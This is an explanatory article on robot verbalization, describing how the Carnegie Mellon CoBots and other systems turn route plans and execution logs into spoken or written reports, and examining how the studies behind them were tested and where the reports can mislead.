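# Verbalization of robot behaviour: how autonomous robots report in words what they did

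## What does it mean for a robot to verbalize what it did?

Robot verbalization means automatically converting a robot's own record of its activity into natural language. The spoken or written report may be a summary, a running narration or an answer to a question. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the idea in 2016 for robots that ran errands in an office building.

Suppose one of these robots brings a package to an office ten minutes late. The person at the door sees a machine with a basket and a touch screen, but can't tell from looking at it which corridors it drove through or what delayed it. It may have waited at an elevator for someone to press the button, met a crowd blocking a hallway, or spent too long on an earlier errand. In *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, Veloso (2017) listed questions people might ask such a robot, including which path it took, what happened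 by the elevator and why it is late.

Even the robot's present state is hard to judge by watching it. In *Enhancing Human Understanding of a Mobile Robot's State and Actions using Expressive Lights*, Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016) showed 42 people nine videos of the robot at a distance, with no speech and no view of its screen. After each video, the viewers chose among four descriptions of what the robot was doing. Half of them saw the robot with coloured lights that signalled progress on a task, a blocked path or a need for help, and they chose correctly 76% of the time. The other half saw it with the lights off and chose correctly 56% of the time. The lights helped, but they show only the robot's current state, so they can't tell someone about its wait for the elevator once it has left.

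### What the execution log contains

The missing history is in the robot's execution log, a time-stamped record of its sensor readings, positions, commands and internal states. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) describes the log of the Carnegie Mellon robots. Their control software consists of modules that exchange messages on named channels, called topics, and the logging system saves every message. More than 50 topics are active while a robot runs, at 60 messages a second. At that rate, 50 topics would produce about 1.8 million messages in a ten-minute trip.

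Perera and Veloso sorted this material into three levels. The execution level covers the robot's position and heading, its speed, its battery voltage, its sensor readings, the path it is following and whether something blocks that path. The task level covers the current task, the time since it began, the estimated time remaining and the tasks in the queue. The human-interaction level covers button presses, speech recognition output, the number of people in view, open doors and the questions the robot asked.

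Robot logs are hard for an untrained reader to understand, and not only because of their volume. A stretch of corridor appears in the data as a change of coordinates, say from (−1.36, 31.22) to (10.79, 30.20) on floor GHC7, and only someone with the map can tell which offices lie between those points. A wait at an elevator may have no entry of its own and may show up only as a position that stays the same for several minutes while the task clock runs on, so a reader has to compare two topics to notice it. Developers keep logs for debugging and know how the robot works, unlike an office worker whose package is late.

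### The definition

In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) say that a robot verbalizes when it turns "its own experience into language" without human help. They present this as a parallel to visualization, since a program can use the same data to draw a trip as a green line on a floor plan or describe it in sentences. "Experience" here means recorded data, so the definition leaves open whether the robot has subjective experience. In their simplest example, the program joins each straight stretch to the turn that follows it. The robot reports that it went straight for 8.5 metres and turned left, went straight for 24.9 metres and turned left again, then went 3.62 metres to its destination.

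Rosenthal and colleagues counted narrating a planned route as verbalization, as well as reporting a completed one, and they did not distinguish between future and past tense. Their program worked from the route plan, the ordered points and straight segments of the intended route. This makes no difference when a trip goes to plan, but it matters a good deal when the robot is late. A program that takes "I went through the 7400 corridor" from the plan will produce that sentence whether the robot drove straight through or stood for five minutes behind a crowd. If the robot went another way and the program still holds the old plan, the sentence is false.

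### Directions, announcements and explanations

Navigation systems also turn routes into sentences, and by the 2016 definition a report in the future tense is the same as a set of driving directions. But directions and reports on past trips serve different listeners. In *Directions Robot*, Bohus, Saw and Horvitz (2014) placed a small humanoid robot on a table near the elevators of a Microsoft building, where it told people how to reach offices and meeting rooms without having made a trip itself. To keep its directions short, the program skipped minor stretches of the path, and on long routes it stopped after a set number of steps and named only the wing where the room would be. These shortcuts are sensible when the listener is about to walk the corridor and can look around. In a report on a past trip, they could omit the detour that made the robot late, and the listener would have no way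 to discover it.

An announcement of what the robot is about to do is even closer to a report, since changing the tense can turn one into the other. But an announcement can match the robot's plan and still turn out false, for example because somebody has locked a door. Later events can't make a report on a finished trip false in this way, and if the log is complete, the evidence needed to get the report right is already there.

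Of these, explanation is the hardest to distinguish from verbalization, and the people who coined the term did not always try to separate the two. Veloso's slides presented verbalization as a way of generating explanations at various levels. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), a master's thesis by one of the three originators, has "explanations" in its title but clearly distinguishes the two. A robot that reports having come via Fifth Avenue has described its path, and if it adds that it did so because this was the shortest path, it has also explained it.

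The description and the explanation need different records to support them. The robot's positions over time are enough for the description. The explanation is true only if the route planner compared this route with others and chose it because it was shortest. A map could confirm that Fifth Avenue was the shortest way, but not that the planner chose it for that reason. To check the explanation, one would want the alternatives the planner considered and the score it gave each. A program could add "because it was the shortest path" to every report, and a log of positions alone would never reveal the error.

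The question "Why are you late?" asks for a reason, but a description will often answer it, such as that the robot stood at the third-floor elevator for eight minutes. The log can confirm that the robot waited and for how long, and the listener can compare the wait with the total delay to see how much it accounts for. Selvaraj's other example is a self-driving car that takes the longer road and justifies this by heavy traffic on the shorter one. Here the traffic is given as the reason for a choice, and comparing times can't show that it affected the software's choice.

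### The CoBots and the people around them

The Carnegie Mellon robots, called CoBots (short for Collaborative Robots), carry messages and objects between offices and escort visitors. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) reported in *CoBots* that four of the robots had driven more than 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings in three years. A CoBot has a basket but no hands, so it asks people nearby to load the basket and press elevator buttons.

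One CoBot served the upper four floors of the building for two hours every weekday over two weeks. It completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, or about four minutes each, and 66 of them involved the elevator. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues divided the time into waiting for help at the start, riding the elevator, driving, standing blocked by an obstacle, and waiting for help at the end. A route drawn on a map doesn't show the waiting or the blockages, which are what the office worker with the late package would want to hear about.

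The researchers, who had to debug the robots, wanted the whole trip in detail, down to the coordinates of each turn. Someone walking beside the robot might ask only how far and how fast they had gone. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that no single report would suit everyone, so they made the vocabulary, the part of the trip covered and the amount of detail adjustable. They based this on earlier research into user preferences and on their own contact with people in the building, but they did not survey the occupants about the reports they wanted.

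### Forerunners

Programs had been turning machine data into speech since the 1990s, often about football. *Rocco* (Voelz, André and colleagues, 1999) describes a commentator for simulated matches in RoboCup, a football competition for robots. From the positions of the players and the ball, the program recognised about 15 kinds of event, such as a pass into the penalty area. It ranked new events by importance and freshness and voiced the top one if it passed a threshold, drawing on some 300 text fragments from real commentary. *Three RoboCup Simulation League Commentator Systems* (Andre, Herzog and colleagues, 2000) compares three programs of this type. *A Team of Humanoid Game Commentators* (Veloso, Armstrong-Crews and colleagues, 2008), from Veloso's own group, describes two humanoid robots that commented on matches between robot dogs on a real pitch. They combined their own camera images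 with the referee's decisions, and a human assistant could feed them events they had missed. Like the earlier programs, they described the behaviour of others rather than their own.

Robot verbalization also draws on automatic route description. In *Using Natural Language Generation in Automatic Route Description* (2005), Dale, Geldof and Prost tried to generate directions from commercial road map data that were closer to those people write. In the examples they collected, people left out obvious steps, pointed to landmarks such as a church, and combined several steps in one sentence, while commercial services gave one instruction per step, usually with a distance. These techniques can easily be used to describe a route that a robot has already travelled. But in 2016, Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no robot that narrated its own plans and sensor data in plain English.

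### Terms and tools

The CoBots' map is a set of points and the edges that join them. Each point is a tuple *p* = (*x*, *y*, *b*, *z*), where *x* and *y* are coordinates, *b* is the building and *z* is the floor. Each edge *e* = ⟨*p*₁, *p*₂, *d*, *t*⟩ links two points and gives the distance *d* between them and the time *t* needed to cross it. Some points have labels such as "Office 7412" or "kitchen", and separate lists record which points belong to which corridor. A route plan consists of a start, a finish, the intermediate points (waypoints) in order and the straight edges between them. For the CoBots, waypoints are the places where the robot turns.

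Grounding means linking a word or phrase to the data or object it refers to. In a simple example from Selvaraj, a program sets a threshold based on a robot's past speeds, then labels speeds above it "fast" and those below it "slow". The CoBots' first reports depended on a map that people had labelled by hand, an approach Selvaraj considered impractical for a robot that moves to a large new building.

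A template is a sentence with blanks that a program fills from data, such as "I took the elevator and went to the [floor]". The CoBots used one for emergencies before the term "verbalization" was introduced. A robot that had waited too long for help filled in its location and situation and emailed the result to its developers. A template cannot add a detail that its author did not foresee, which guards against invented details but limits what a report can cover. For example, Rosenthal and colleagues wrote five templates for reports in terms of rooms and corridors, and none has a blank for a wait.

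Many later systems instead use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can describe events for which nobody wrote a template, but it can also produce fluent sentences that nothing in the log supports. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can describe what a robot's camera recorded without a person labelling the scene first.

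A scene graph lists the objects in a place and their spatial relations, such as the cup being on the counter and the counter being beside the sink. It gives a program a compact way to compare a room before and after an action. If the cup was on the counter and is now on the floor, one relation has changed, and the robot can report that change.

Episodic memory, a term from psychology, is a stored record of particular past events, organised so that a person or program can search it. It might include a robot's wait at an elevator on Tuesday afternoon, whereas a map would show that the elevator exists. Perera and Veloso proposed using the robot's execution log as its memory. Logs are chronological and slow to search, so they built an index with one entry per task, filed by starting time. Each entry gave the task's type and details, how long it took and how far the robot travelled. To find the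 longest delivery of the past three days, the program then compares a few dozen entries instead of reading millions of messages.

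## How does a robot turn a route into sentences at a chosen level of detail?

The Carnegie Mellon researchers' 2016 program for the CoBots takes a route, a labelled map and a setting, and fills templates with data from the route. The setting is a triple (*a*, *l*, *s*) of abstraction, which determines the report's vocabulary; locality, which determines the part of the route it covers; and specificity, which determines how many details it gives. *Verbalization*, by Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, calls the set of all reports that a route can produce the route's verbalization space.

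### The map and the route plan

The map *M* = ⟨*P*, *E*⟩ consists of the CoBots' labelled points *P* and the edges *E* that join them. It covers three buildings connected by bridges. Each floor has its own coordinate system, so a point on the third floor may not be directly below the point with the same *x* and *y* on the seventh. Elevators and bridges link the floor maps, so the robot can plan trips across several floors.

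A route plan contains only geometry, so the robot takes the place names in its report from the map. The map labels rooms by number and type (office, lab, kitchen, bathroom, elevator, stairs, printer) and lists the points in each corridor or bridge. A point in an open area may belong to no corridor, and a point where two hallways cross may belong to both.

### Abstraction, locality and specificity

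Abstraction has four levels. Level 1 uses the map's own coordinates. Level 2 uses turn angles, distances and times. Level 3 uses left turns, right turns and straight segments. Level 4 uses landmarks, which are the rooms, corridors, bridges and elevators that people have labelled.

Locality determines whether a report covers the whole route, a region (a building or a single floor), or the surroundings of one landmark. For a landmark such as the eighth-floor kitchen, the program keeps the part of the route within a fixed distance of it.

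Specificity also has three values. A general picture treats the route as one piece, a summary has one piece for each floor of each building, and a detailed narrative describes every edge of the route. Four levels of abstraction, three localities and three specificities make 36 possible settings. A user can state a preference, or a program can infer one. The group soon let people choose through dialogue.

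The table below shows what a report on a whole route contains at each combination of abstraction and specificity, as Selvaraj sets it out.

| | General picture | Summary | Detailed narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: coordinates** | Start and finish points | Start and finish points on each floor | Start and finish points of the route, time for each edge |
| **Level 2: measurements** | Total distance and time | Distance and time on each floor | Angle of each turn, distance and time for each edge |
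| **Level 3: turns** | Total distance and time | Distance and turn angles on each floor | Direction of each turn, distance for each edge |
| **Level 4: landmarks** | First and last landmark | First and last landmark on each floor | Every landmark on the way |

Some of these entries don't quite match the definitions. Level 3 is supposed to replace angles and distances with turns and straight segments, but it keeps distances throughout and angles in summaries. Read literally, the detailed narrative at Level 1 gives the coordinates of the start and finish but not those of the turns, which the researchers had said they might want. The landmark entries matter most, because they contain no times or distances at any specificity.

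### The seven steps

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso named their procedure the Variable Verbalization algorithm. It has seven steps:

1. The program reads the setting (*a*, *l*, *s*).
2. It chooses a vocabulary to match the abstraction *a*. For landmarks, this is the long list of labelled places. The other levels need only a few terms, such as points, degrees, metres, left turns, right turns and u-turns.
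3. It annotates the route, attaching to each point the information that the vocabulary calls for, such as a corridor name or the distance to the next turn.
4. It cuts the route down to the locality *l*. For a region, it compares each point's building and floor with those requested. For a landmark, it calculates each point's distance from that place. What remains has its own start and finish.
5. It divides the remaining route into segments according to the specificity *s*. Each segment will become one clause.
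6. It fills a template for each segment.
7. It joins the clauses into a finished report.

Because the program cuts the route before dividing it, a general picture of the seventh floor gives only the distance travelled on that floor. The program also does no reasoning about language. It can name a kitchen because someone labelled that point on the map, and if the label is wrong, every report that uses it will be wrong too.

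### From Office 3201 to Office 7416

The main example in *Verbalization* is a trip from Office 3201, on the third floor of the Gates building, to Office 7416 on the seventh. The robot goes down the 3200 corridor and turns right to reach the elevator. On the seventh floor it crosses a bridge, turns left at the kitchen, follows the 7400 corridor and takes the first right into the office.

Suppose a researcher asks for a detailed narrative of the whole route in terms of landmarks. The program labels every point on the route and merges neighbouring points that have the same label, which leaves seven segments. It then fills in one template for each segment.

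| Segment | Label | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Office 3201 | "I started from Office 3201" |
| *s*₂ | 3200 corridor | "I went through the 3200 corridor" |
| *s*₃ | Elevator | "I took the elevator to the seventh floor" |
| *s*₄ | Seventh-floor bridge | "I took the 7th floor bridge" |
| *s*₅ | Kitchen | "I passed the kitchen" |
| *s*₆ | 7400 corridor | "I went through the 7400 corridor" |
| *s*₇ | Office 7416 | "I reached Office 7416" |

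The last step joins the clauses with "then" into a single sentence of 47 words. The sentence mentions none of the three turns, because the landmark templates have no blank for a turn. Someone who knows the building can work out the turns, but a newcomer couldn't retrace the route from this report.

To avoid repetition, the program picks some verbs at random from pairs it treats as synonyms. For corridors it chooses between "went through" and "took", which mean much the same. For rooms it chooses between "visited" and "passed", even though these differ in meaning. The robot in the example drove past the kitchen, but on another run the program could report that it visited the kitchen. For a robot that delivers packages, "visited" would wrongly suggest that it stopped there.

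In the second example, from the same trip, someone walking with the robot wants to know only how far they went on the seventh floor. The settings are measurements (Level 2), the seventh-floor region and a general picture. The program labels every edge of the route with its distance, discards the points on the third floor, and treats the rest of the route as one segment. It then reports that the robot travelled 56.18 metres on the seventh floor and took 75 seconds. The report would omit a long wait at the third-floor elevator, since the listener asked only about the seventh floor.

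### One short route at several levels

The effect of the settings is easier to see on a simpler route, such as the one with stretches of 8.5, 24.9 and 3.62 metres and a left turn after each of the first two. *Verbalization* gives only one report of this route, and that report matches a detailed narrative at the level of turns. The table below paraphrases it. The other sentences in the table are invented examples that follow Selvaraj's table. They are based on the assumptions that the robot starts at (0, 0), sets off along the *x*-axis, makes right-angled turns and drives at a steady 0.75 metres a second. The lab, the corridor and the printer room are also invented.

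| Setting | Report |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, general picture | I went from (0, 0) to (4.88, 24.9). |
| Coordinates, detailed narrative | I went from (0, 0) to (4.88, 24.9). The three stretches took 11, 33 and 5 seconds. |
| Measurements, general picture | I travelled 37.02 metres in 49 seconds. |
| Measurements, detailed narrative | I drove 8.5 metres in 11 seconds, turned 90 degrees left, drove 24.9 metres in 33 seconds, turned 90 degrees left and drove 3.62 metres in 5 seconds. |
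| Turns, general picture | I travelled 37.02 metres in 49 seconds. |
| Turns, detailed narrative (from *Verbalization*, paraphrased) | I drove 8.5 metres, turned left, drove 24.9 metres, turned left again and drove 3.62 metres to the destination. |
| Landmarks, general picture | I started from the lab and reached the printer room. |
| Landmarks, detailed narrative | I started from the lab, then I went through the long corridor, then I reached the printer room. |

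The reports differ in what a reader can work out from them. A reader can calculate from the two pairs of coordinates that the start and finish are 25.4 metres apart in a straight line, but not that the robot drove 37.02 metres. The detailed report in measurements contains enough to redraw the whole path. It also contains everything in the detailed report in turns, so a program could turn the first into the second by dropping the times and replacing "90 degrees left" with "left".

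The step from turns to landmarks is different because it uses names from the labelled map that are not in the route. Simplifying "24.9 metres" cannot produce "the long corridor". Landmark reports leave out the measurements but add information that the other levels lack, so the four levels don't simply run from more information to less.

### What the 2016 test measured

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso randomly generated 12 routes that stayed on one floor of the Gates building and 12 that crossed several floors. They ran the algorithm on each route at all 36 settings and counted the words and numbers in the resulting 864 reports. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the abstraction level. Summaries averaged 14 to 21 words and general pictures 10 to 18.

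Among the shorter reports, those based on landmarks used more words than those based on measurements or turns, since describing places takes more words than giving distances and times. Landmark reports contained almost no numbers, except for the office numbers in detailed narratives. Limiting a report to a region or the surroundings of a landmark made it shorter but did not change these patterns.

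The researchers set out only to show that the settings change the output, and the word counts confirm this. The result was expected, since the program writes a single clause for a general picture and many for a detailed narrative. The test did not measure accuracy, so a programming error that swapped every "left" and "right" would not have changed the counts. It also did not measure comprehension, because nobody read the reports and then answered questions about the routes. It therefore can't show whether a developer learns more from 104 words than from 14, or whether an office worker would rather hear about corridors than metres.

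In 2022, Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter tested how well people could predict a robot's path after receiving an explanation of it, in *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*. Participants also had a dot-tracking task, so the researchers could measure how much attention they paid to the robot instead. The explanations significantly affected how well people predicted the path. The explanations that freed the most attention for the dot-tracking task were concise and required no mental transformation, such as working out where the robot's left is from one's own position.

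This partly supports offering short reports, and perhaps using landmarks rather than turns, since a landmark such as a kitchen is the same from any direction. But the participants used the descriptions to anticipate a path, not to learn about a completed trip.

### Are the three axes independent?

*Verbalization* describes abstraction, locality and specificity as orthogonal. This is true in one sense, because a user can change any of them without changing the others, and the program accepts all 36 combinations.

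But many of these combinations give the same report. A summary has one phrase for each floor, so on a single-floor route it is identical to the general picture. The researchers noticed this in their results, where half of the routes stayed on one floor and brought the average length of a summary down towards that of a general picture. The two reports also match on longer routes when the listener asks about one floor, because the program cuts the route to that floor before dividing it. Measurements and turns also coincide in a general picture, since both give the total distance and time.

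For a single-floor route, the 36 settings produce 14 different reports, apart from the random choice of verbs, if the region is the floor the robot drove on. That region covers the whole route, so the three localities become two. For each locality, general pictures and summaries are identical and come in three versions (coordinates, distance and time, or landmarks), while detailed narratives come in four, making seven reports. The total rises to 16 if summaries that describe the route in turns include angles, as in Selvaraj's table, because they then differ from the general picture.

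Duplicate settings do little harm, since a listener who asks for a summary of a short trip will probably be content with one sentence. A more serious problem is that abstraction controls both the vocabulary and the kind of fact reported. A listener who switches from measurements to landmarks gets names instead of numbers, but also loses the time the trip took. No setting produces a sentence such as "I spent three minutes in the 7400 corridor", which combines a place name with a duration. For an office worker whose package is late, this would often be the most useful sentence. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso left the space open to further parameters, so a programmer could add a separate setting for time and templates with a blank for it.

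### A planned route and the route the robot took

A new template would help only if the program had the right times to put in it. In the 2016 method, measurements may use either "expected or actual traversal time", and the test used route plans. The example of 56.18 metres in 75 seconds gives a speed of 0.749 metres a second, as one would expect if the planner had divided the distance by a fixed speed of 0.75 metres a second and rounded the result. But a robot with a clear corridor might well have taken the same time, so the figures don't settle which kind of time the program used. The listener can't tell from the sentence either, because "took 75 seconds" reads as a measurement in both cases.

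Selvaraj's thesis is not entirely consistent about whether the algorithm uses execution data. It describes the algorithm as able to analyse log files and live data from the robot, and an introductory example lists execution data among the inputs. But the inputs in the formal statement include only the route, the user's preference and the map, and the thesis repeats the 2016 test on route plans. A programmer could give the algorithm a route taken from the log, but the published examples don't show how to extract one.

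The difference between the planned and the actual route mattered for the CoBots because they changed routes during operation. Veloso and colleagues describe how CoBot-2 was on its way to a delivery when CoBot-4 detected a blocked hallway on its path. The scheduling program made a new plan, and CoBot-2 took another route.

If the verbalization program still used the original plan, its report would include a hallway that CoBot-2 never drove through. If it used the new plan, the report would include the right hallways but leave out the blockage and the change of route. A plan made halfway through the trip may also begin at the robot's current position, so the report will start in the middle of the trip unless the program joins the new plan to the part already driven.

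A report can also leave out delays. In an invented example, a CoBot completes the seventh-floor part of the trip to Office 7416 in 75 seconds on Monday but takes 240 seconds on Tuesday because a crowd on the bridge holds it up for 165 seconds. If the robot describes its route by landmarks, its reports for the two days are the same, and asking for more detail wouldn't help because higher specificity adds landmarks but never times.

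The listener could ask for measurements instead. If the program used the crossing times stored in the map, it would report 75 seconds for both days, which would be false for Tuesday. If it used times from the execution log, a general picture would give 240 seconds for Tuesday, and a detailed narrative would show which edge had taken so long. To mention the crowd, the program would also need a record of what had blocked the robot.

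Both problems come mainly from the algorithm's input data. The steps that label, cut and divide a route would work just as well on a route the robot had actually driven, but someone would first have to reduce a long series of logged positions to a manageable number of points and decide which parts of the path to describe.

### Sentences from the driven path

In *Robot Language Learning, Generation, and Comprehension* (2015), Barrett, Bronikowski and colleagues at Purdue University generated sentences from the path a robot had driven. A person steered the robot by remote control through a room with four or five objects, such as chairs, tables, stools, boxes, bags and cones. The robot estimated its position from its wheel rotation and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning. It saved these estimates, which were usually within 20 centimetres of its true position, in a time-stamped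 log.

The reports describe the path in relation to the objects, for example that the robot went towards the stool and then behind the chair to the right of the stool. The system learned the meanings of "towards" and "behind" from examples, so no programmer had to define them. Barrett, Bronikowski and colleagues (2017), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Language)*, had online workers describe 250 driven paths, collecting three descriptions of each. The system began with random word meanings and adjusted them step by step to make the descriptions as probable as possible given the paths.

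It represents a preposition by two angles. The position angle is the direction from the object to the robot. The velocity angle is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction to the object. For each angle α, the system learns a von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve for directions:

ν(α | μ, κ) = e^(κ cos(α − μ)) / (2π *I*₀(κ))

Here μ is the most likely angle and κ controls how tightly the probability gathers around it. The term *I*₀(κ) makes the total probability equal to 1. When κ is zero, all angles are equally likely. The score of a preposition is the product of its two distributions. For "towards", only the velocity angle matters, and it should be close to zero because the robot is heading for the object. The score for "left of" depends only on the position angle.

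To produce a sentence, the system works through the path in this order:

1. It takes the logged positions, recorded 50 times a second, and keeps one for every 5 centimetres of travel.
2. At each remaining point, it scores every preposition with every object and keeps the most probable pair, such as "towards" and "stool".
3. It merges consecutive points that have the same pair into one interval and discards very short intervals.
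4. It finds a phrase that identifies each object. If there is only one stool, "the stool" is enough. If there are two chairs, it adds a description such as "which is left of the table".
5. It joins the phrases into a sentence in the order in which the robot drove.

An ideal sentence would be entirely true of the path, fit no other path in the same room, and be as short as possible. These aims conflict, so the system looks for a reasonable balance. Even finding the shortest unambiguous description of an object can take too much computation to be practical, so the system adds details one at a time, preferring unusual ones, until the description fits only one object.

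Because the input is the driven path, the sentence includes a detour if it lasts long enough to survive the third step, but it doesn't include a delay. During the invented wait of 165 seconds on the bridge, a robot like this would record 8,250 positions without travelling another 5 centimetres. The first step would discard nearly all of them, and the sentence would be the same as for an uninterrupted drive. Using the actual path corrects errors about where the robot went, but to report a wait, the program must also keep the times and be able to describe them.

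In both Purdue studies, people compared the sentences with the paths, unlike in the 2016 test of the CoBots' program. In the 2015 study, the judges marked each phrase as true or false of the path and rated how much of the path a sentence covered. The averages were 94.6% for correctness and 85.6% for completeness. These figures also include a second task, in which the robot drove by itself to follow written instructions.

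In the 2017 study, online workers judged sentences for 100 new paths. The generated sentences scored 78.6% when averaged over correctness and completeness, while sentences written by people scored 82.4% on one set of paths and 85.3% on another. The workers found the length about right for 39.1% of the generated sentences and 58.1% of the human-written ones.

The training data and the scoring both changed between 2015 and 2017, so the drop doesn't mean that the system got worse. The 2015 version learned from artificial sentences built with a small fixed grammar, while the 2017 version learned from whatever the online workers wrote, including mistakes. Scoring went from judging each phrase to choosing one of five percentage bands for the whole sentence. The three judges all gave the same answer for only 26.5% of the pairs of path and sentence, and three different answers for 19.4%. The comparison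 with human sentences in the same study, which showed a gap of four to seven points, is therefore more informative than either score alone.

The Purdue system has limits that the CoBots' program doesn't. It offers no choice of vocabulary, coverage or detail, and the experiments took place in a single room instead of a building with several floors. It also requires the objects' locations, though Bronikowski's 2016 dissertation, *Grounding robot motion in natural language and visual perception*, added a method for finding and naming the objects from the robot's video. A person drove the robot by remote control, so there was no planned route for it to depart from. The sentences describe where the robot went, but not whether it was supposed to go there.

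Questions put to an autonomous robot are often about the difference between the route it planned and the one it drove. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a rover travelling from Waypoint A to Waypoint B. Its software interprets sensor data as an obstacle, abandons the trip to B and sends the rover to Waypoint C. The operator then asks why it went to C instead of B. A program with only the original plan would report a trip to B, and one with only the driven path would report a trip to C, so neither could report that the rover changed its destination.

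In the proposed design, the component that makes decisions receives the sensor data, forms the belief that there is an obstacle and changes the plan. With a trace of these events, the rover could answer that its sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B and that it must not collide with obstacles. This example illustrates the design and does not describe a trial with a real rover. The sensors could also have been wrong and the way to B clear, so the paper suggests sending the operator an image of the supposed obstacle along with the words.

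## How does a person tell the robot what to report?

People outside the laboratory will ask a robot how far it went on the seventh floor, or simply how it got here, rather than ask for "Level 2, Region, General Picture". A program therefore has to work out which abstraction, locality and specificity would suit them. Some words are strong hints. "Exactly" suggests a detailed narrative, "your whole path" suggests the full route, and "near the elevator" suggests the surroundings of one landmark. Many requests give no hint about one or two of the axes, so the program needs a default for those.

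### Learning from 2,400 requests

In 2016, Perera, Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso collected such requests from 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. The participants imagined that a CoBot had just arrived at their office and they wanted to know how it had got there. On each of 12 pages, they wrote a request for one kind of report, read an example of it, and then wrote a request for the opposite kind.

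The instructions never mentioned the verbalization space, but each prompt targeted one end of one axis. For example, on one page, participants were asked how they would get the robot to "thoroughly recount its path", and then how they would request a briefer version. The researchers could therefore label all 2,400 requests automatically by prompt. But a label reflects what the prompt targeted, which the participant's words may not convey. One participant wrote "How did you get here?", which would fit almost any setting.

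The program had to assign each request one of six labels, for the high and low ends of the three axes. One method, a naive Bayes classifier, counts how often each word appears under each label and picks the label that makes the words of a new request most probable. It was right 72.1% of the time with single words and 69% with pairs of neighbouring words, most of which are rare in a collection of this size. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word, did slightly better at 73.4%. Each label had 400 requests, so random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

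The six labels leave out the middle of every axis. None of them stands for a summary, a single floor or a report in measurements, so none fits the question about the distance on the seventh floor. The program also picks only one label per request. If someone asks the robot to say briefly what happened near the elevator, the program can act on "briefly" or "near the elevator" but not both, and the person has to ask again.

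### Follow-up requests

A follow-up request changes only one of the three values. In the demonstration, a user asks the robot to say exactly how it got here. The program selects a detailed narrative, and the robot reports that it started at Office 7717, passed Office 7416, went through the 7400 corridor and an open area, and reached Office 7501. The user then asks to hear only about the open area, which changes the locality. Finally, the user asks the robot to rephrase this in terms of what it computed. The abstraction drops to Level 1, and the robot gives coordinates, still only for the open area.

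The first of these also gives a time for each stretch, including 42 seconds for the 7400 corridor, which the landmark reports in *Verbalization* do not. The program still worked from a route plan, so this may be an expected time.

Seven people then tried the system with a CoBot. The researchers explained the three axes, showed each person a report at a random setting, and told them which way to change the setting. Each person made three requests for each of four paths, 84 in all. The program identified the intended change in 46 of them, or 55%, well below its score on the survey.

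| | Report matched expectations | Almost matched | Did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended change identified** | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| **Another change identified** | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |

The researchers report an overall success rate of 64%, counting as successes all 46 requests in the top row and the eight full matches in the bottom row. Those 54 successes include eight reports that the users said did not match. Counting only full matches gives 40 out of 84, or 48%.

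Some of the disagreement came from the users. One person who was supposed to ask for a shorter report instead wrote "Tell me about your whole path". The program extended the report from the area around the elevator to the entire route, and the person was satisfied.

The researchers were not very worried about errors, because a user can always ask again. This is reasonable when the robot gets the level of detail wrong, since anyone who asked for a brief report can see that they got a long one. But they couldn't tell from the report that the 42 seconds was wrong.

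### Questions about past tasks

The three axes adjust a report on one route, so a person can't use them to ask about many trips, such as how long deliveries usually take. In 2018, Perera and Veloso translated such questions into searches of the CoBots' logs. Each search combines an operation, such as finding the largest value or the average, with filters for the type of task, the place, the person, the object and the dates.

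Suppose someone asks for the shortest time the robot took to escort a visitor in the last three days. The program marks "shortest" as the operation, "time" as the quantity, "escort" as the task and "last three days" as the period. It then looks up each phrase in its saved meanings. If people have used a phrase in several senses, the program prefers the most frequent one. If the phrase is new, the robot asks what it means and saves the answer.

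Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions from 20 people, starting with an empty store. They counted an error whenever the robot had to ask or chose the wrong meaning. By the end, it made fewer than two errors in every seven questions. But new phrases kept turning up, and many appeared only once.

They also had the robot give enough detail for the listener to check an answer. When asked about its shortest task, the robot replies that it took 42 seconds, leaving Office 713 at 1:41:01 and reaching Office 706 at 1:41:43. In another of their examples, the robot reports 14 escort tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds. Dividing the total by 14 gives 154.50, so two digits were probably swapped, which a listener who heard only the average could not have noticed.

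### Choosing the robot's objective

A person who hears about a planned route may want to change the route as well as the wording. *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020) kept locality, specificity and vocabulary from the 2016 work and added the robot's objective, such as the shortest or the safest route.

In the example, a robot moves on a grid of 25 squares. Its planner uses a Markov decision process, a model that assigns a probability and a reward to each possible result of an action. The robot reaches the intended square with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise stays put or moves another way. To find the shortest route, the planner subtracts a point for every square the robot crosses. To find the safest, it subtracts points only for squares in a crowded passage, so the robot takes a longer route.

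New preferences can change where the robot goes if they change the objective, but not if they change only the vocabulary, so the system compares each new set of preferences with the previous one. If the objective is the same, it asks whether the user only wants the same plan described differently. If the objective has changed, it asks for confirmation before making a new plan. This works only until the robot sets off, because new preferences cannot change a trip that is already finished.

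Users could also ask why the robot moves east at a certain square rather than take another action. The answer is always that moving east is part of the best plan for the objective and that another action can't guarantee it. The template has no blank for how much worse the alternative would be, so the user gets the same answer whether the other way is one square longer or leads into a dead end.

Boggess and colleagues tested the system online with 88 people. Each participant chose their preferences from menus, then compared a personalised explanation with a basic one in nine examples. Participants were more satisfied with the personalised explanations but did not report understanding them any better. They preferred the personalised version in 57% of the individual comparisons, but 92% of participants preferred it overall when asked at the end. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may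 have liked having a say.

A typical personalised explanation was that the robot moves up because this leads to the shortest route, while the basic one was that it moves north towards the destination. Only the personalised version gave a reason, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the reason rather than the personalisation.

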